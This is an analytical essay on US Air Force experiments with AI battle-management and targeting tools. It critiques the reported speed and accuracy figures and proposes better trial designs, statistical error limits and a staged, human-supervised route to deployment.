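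The battle managers first worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software, which cut their average decision time to a seventh of what it had been. Compared with people working alone, the programs responded to more than twice as many problems and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par" with human error. Everyone worked without the software first, so practice may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of a sevenfold difference.

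In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six company teams and one military team had to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. The Pentagon's own account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025), reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) adds that these programs ranked their solutions by the situation and the commander's intent.

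In one case, only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid. The organisers estimated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. If a program offered 300 options for a problem, 90 of them would be invalid at the 70 per cent rate, and 30 would be invalid at 90 per cent.

Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who represents his service on the team that runs DASH, gave a less flattering description. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But not all of the software's options were viable. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. General Claude partly blamed the short development time, and expected that people would have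 to check such plans for the foreseeable future.

"Hallucinations" is the outlet's word. It usually means that a language model has made something up, whereas the general's example is a real weapon that suits the target but not the weather. This mistake may be more worrying, because staff would quickly notice a weapon that didn't exist.

The published figures for DASH 2 are also hard to reconcile. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but DefenseScoop reports that the organisers put the gain at sixteen times. Ten options against three is about a three-fold increase, while the official figure is thirty-fold. Some figures may describe a program's calculation and others a crew's whole decision, but without a published method a reader can't tell.

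DASH 3 took place in September 2025, again with seven teams, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. This time the task was to generate whole courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes problems that included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

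*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports the official results. The software generated plans in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, time and routes, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Evaluators considered 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The organisers watched for hallucinations and observed none.

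The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. It is therefore unclear whether the DASH 3 tools would have avoided the infrared mistake that General Claude described two months after DASH 2.

### The experiments of 2026 and the methods behind the tools

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a larger event called MASH, which joined three kinds of program into one process. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second chose the means, and the third planned the support the action would need. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes an Air Force captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six with the software. This is one crew's impression, reported without an error rate. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind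 DASH, told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Joining programs makes accuracy at each step more important. The Air Force's model divides the work of producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and DASH 3 covered one of them. If software got each step right 97 per cent of the time, and errors at different steps were independent, only 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors. Staff could catch some of the flawed plans if they had time to check the intermediate steps.

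Another DASH followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured crews in real time, with and without the companies' tools, and scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed partway through. These are useful improvements, but the release has no performance figures.

Nobody has said publicly whether any DASH tool learned by playing games. The official accounts refer to AI, machine learning and, when discussing hallucinations, large language models. Defense and Munitions reports that one company, Raft, called its tool "agentic AI" and claimed a 99 per cent success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations. Neither description shows how the tool learned. Ohlund said the July 2026 experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against other decision-makers. But a program can use game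 theory without having trained on a game, as RAND's personnel-recovery model did.

DASH is therefore evidence about AI planning tools in general. It can't show that skill from games transferred to a headquarters.

### Was DASH 3 a fair comparison?

The releases include no sample sizes. If 97 per cent means 29 plans out of 30, the tool's true rate could plausibly be as low as 83 per cent. If it means 291 out of 300, the true rate is probably at least 94 per cent. Both figures are well above 48 per cent, and about 20 independent plans from each side would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the reported one. The missing sample sizes therefore matter less than the conditions of the comparison.

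The organisers compared people with the best of several tools and didn't publish the other tools' scores, so the winner's score may partly reflect luck. If seven equally good programs each produced viable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges rated 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 89 per cent through luck alone. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 points, but a buyer would still want to see the winner repeat its score on new problems.

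Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the people outside their normal training by setting a one-hour limit and problems that involved several kinds of forces. Most knew air operations best, and one junior airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. A crew working on familiar problems with its own equipment might have scored well above 48 per cent.

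Both sides received the same briefing, probably about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. But the company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The "under one minute" figure excludes the time this took. Crews given the same chance to turn the briefing into checklists might have forgotten less of it.

Judges also had to assess the plans' viability without seeing them carried out. The Air Force hasn't published who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from software. Even a feasible plan can fail against an enemy who expects it.

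Even a viable plan may need more work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. If a crew spends ten minutes finishing a plan that took one minute to generate, it still saves 42 per cent of the original 19 minutes, compared with about 95 per cent if it uses the plan unchanged.

The organisers have reasonable answers to some of these objections. The scenario was new to the software as well, and Ohlund argues that commanders will face problems of this kind in future wars. People forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure, while the best programs retained all of it, and that advantage would also matter in a real headquarters. Using classified networks could have delayed new software by months and would have made it harder for companies and allies to take part.

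The 2025 events also had a more modest aim than proving a product ready. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that the results should show whether the process improved, not whether one vendor beat another. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he says a new capability has to be measured against a baseline. Ohlund said none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use.

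Given that aim, the results justify more development, because the programs matched people's accuracy after a week or two of coding. Deciding whether to rely on one would take a different kind of trial.

### Designing a better trial

A better trial would compare crews alone, software alone and crews using the software. The headquarters needs to know whether the crew's edits make the software's plans worse.

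Suppose 12 crews each attempt the same 60 problems, 30 with the software and 30 without. Six crews start with the software and six without, so practice doesn't favour either condition. Each problem also goes to six crews with the software and six without, so neither condition gets the easier problems. The software then attempts all 60 alone.

Every group gets the same information and preparation time, and any time that developers spend converting data counts as preparation. Each group submits one plan per problem, so a program that generates 300 options has to select one, as a commander would.

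Officers who have no contact with the developers write the problems, and the developers hand over the final software before anyone opens the problems. At MASH, developers sat directly behind the operators and changed their programs during the event. That is a good way to improve software, but the resulting scores don't show how well it will perform on problems its developers haven't seen.

Before judging starts, someone rewrites all the plans in a common format so that their style doesn't reveal their source. Two judges score each plan separately. An opposing team then plays against a sample of the plans in a simulator, which may expose weaknesses that the judges missed.

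The judges should also grade errors by severity.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Minor | The plan lists the wrong radio frequency for a routine report |
| Repairable | One tanker has to refuel two groups at the same time |
| Mission failure | An aircraft carries an infrared weapon to a target under thick cloud |
| Dangerous | The plan directs a strike at a position that friendly troops now occupy |

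A single viability score would be the same for two tools that each produced acceptable plans 97 per cent of the time, even if one made only repairable mistakes in the remaining 3 per cent and the other sent weapons towards friendly troops.

The organisers can also measure automation bias directly by planting known errors in some of the software's plans and counting how many the crews catch. They should leave these plans out of the main comparison and tell the crews about the errors afterwards.

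Detecting smaller differences requires much larger trials. A trial needs about 200 independent plans from each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a group whose plans are viable 90 per cent of the time from one at 80 per cent. The 12 crews would produce 360 plans in each condition, but plans from the same crew or for the same problem tend to share strengths and mistakes, so they would provide less information than 360 independent plans.

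### What 300 clean trials prove

Dangerous errors may be too rare to appear in a trial at all. Suppose a tool completes 300 independent trials without one. If its true rate of dangerous errors were p, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the rate of dangerous errors, p, is 1 per cent, the chance of a tool getting through 300 trials without one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5 per cent, which here is 0.99 per cent. So 300 trials without a dangerous error show only that the rate is probably below about 1 per cent.

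A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.

| Trials without a dangerous error | Upper limit on the error rate, with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If 1 per cent of a tool's plans contained a dangerous error, a headquarters that used 20 of its plans a day would get a dangerous one every five days on average. One dangerous error in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the rate of such errors to about 1.6 per cent.

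The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the judges recognise every dangerous error. Running 300 slight variations of one airstrike doesn't count as 300 independent trials. The limit also doesn't hold against an enemy who searches for weaknesses, so the team still needs robustness tests.

Human judges can't realistically review 30,000 plans. Software can, but it only catches mistakes defined in advance. For dangerous errors that only an officer would recognise, the limit will stay much higher, so a person needs to keep checking the plans.

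### What each stage of use should require

A headquarters can start using a tool before it has evidence for every use, as long as early mistakes do little harm. It could introduce the tool in four stages.

| Stage | What the tool does | What it needs before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Plans for simulated problems | A defined task, agreed measures and a simple rule or solver to compare it with |
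| Shadow use | Plans from live data, but nobody acts on its plans | Good results on unseen problems, a search for weaknesses, and security approval |
| Advice | Offers plans that staff can change or reject | Good shadow results, and a trial in which crews do better with it than without it |
| Limited action | Makes reversible changes within set limits | A low enough limit on dangerous errors, tested ways to stop it, and staff who can take over |

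Shadow use collects trials with little extra effort. At 20 plans a day, a tool would reach 300 trials in 15 days and 3,000 in five months, though some of those plans would be too similar to count as independent. Shadow use also tests the tool on the headquarters' own data. The DASH organisers want to move successful programs to classified networks. Real data there may differ from the unclassified substitutes, so crews should repeat the comparison with and without the software on those networks.

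Nobody carries out the tool's plans during shadow use, so officers and an opposing team have to judge the most important differences between its plans and the staff's.

In the advice stage, the headquarters should keep measuring how long staff take to reach a final decision, since checking and repairing plans can use up the time the software saves. It should also keep planting errors during exercises, because staff who checked carefully in the first week may stop once the tool has been right for a month.

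The evidence required before a tool is allowed limited action should depend on the harm a mistake could do. For a tool that moves tankers between orbits when every mission has fuel to spare, an upper limit of 1 per cent on bad changes might be acceptable if staff can reverse them in time. The same limit would be far too high for a tool that sends targets to weapons.

Approval at any stage should apply to one version of the software, for one task and a stated range of conditions. After an update, the team should repeat any tests whose results the change could affect. It should run a new round of shadow use when the enemy fields new equipment or the tool moves to another theatre. If the tool makes a dangerous error, it should go back at least one stage until the team has found the cause and tested the fix on new problems.
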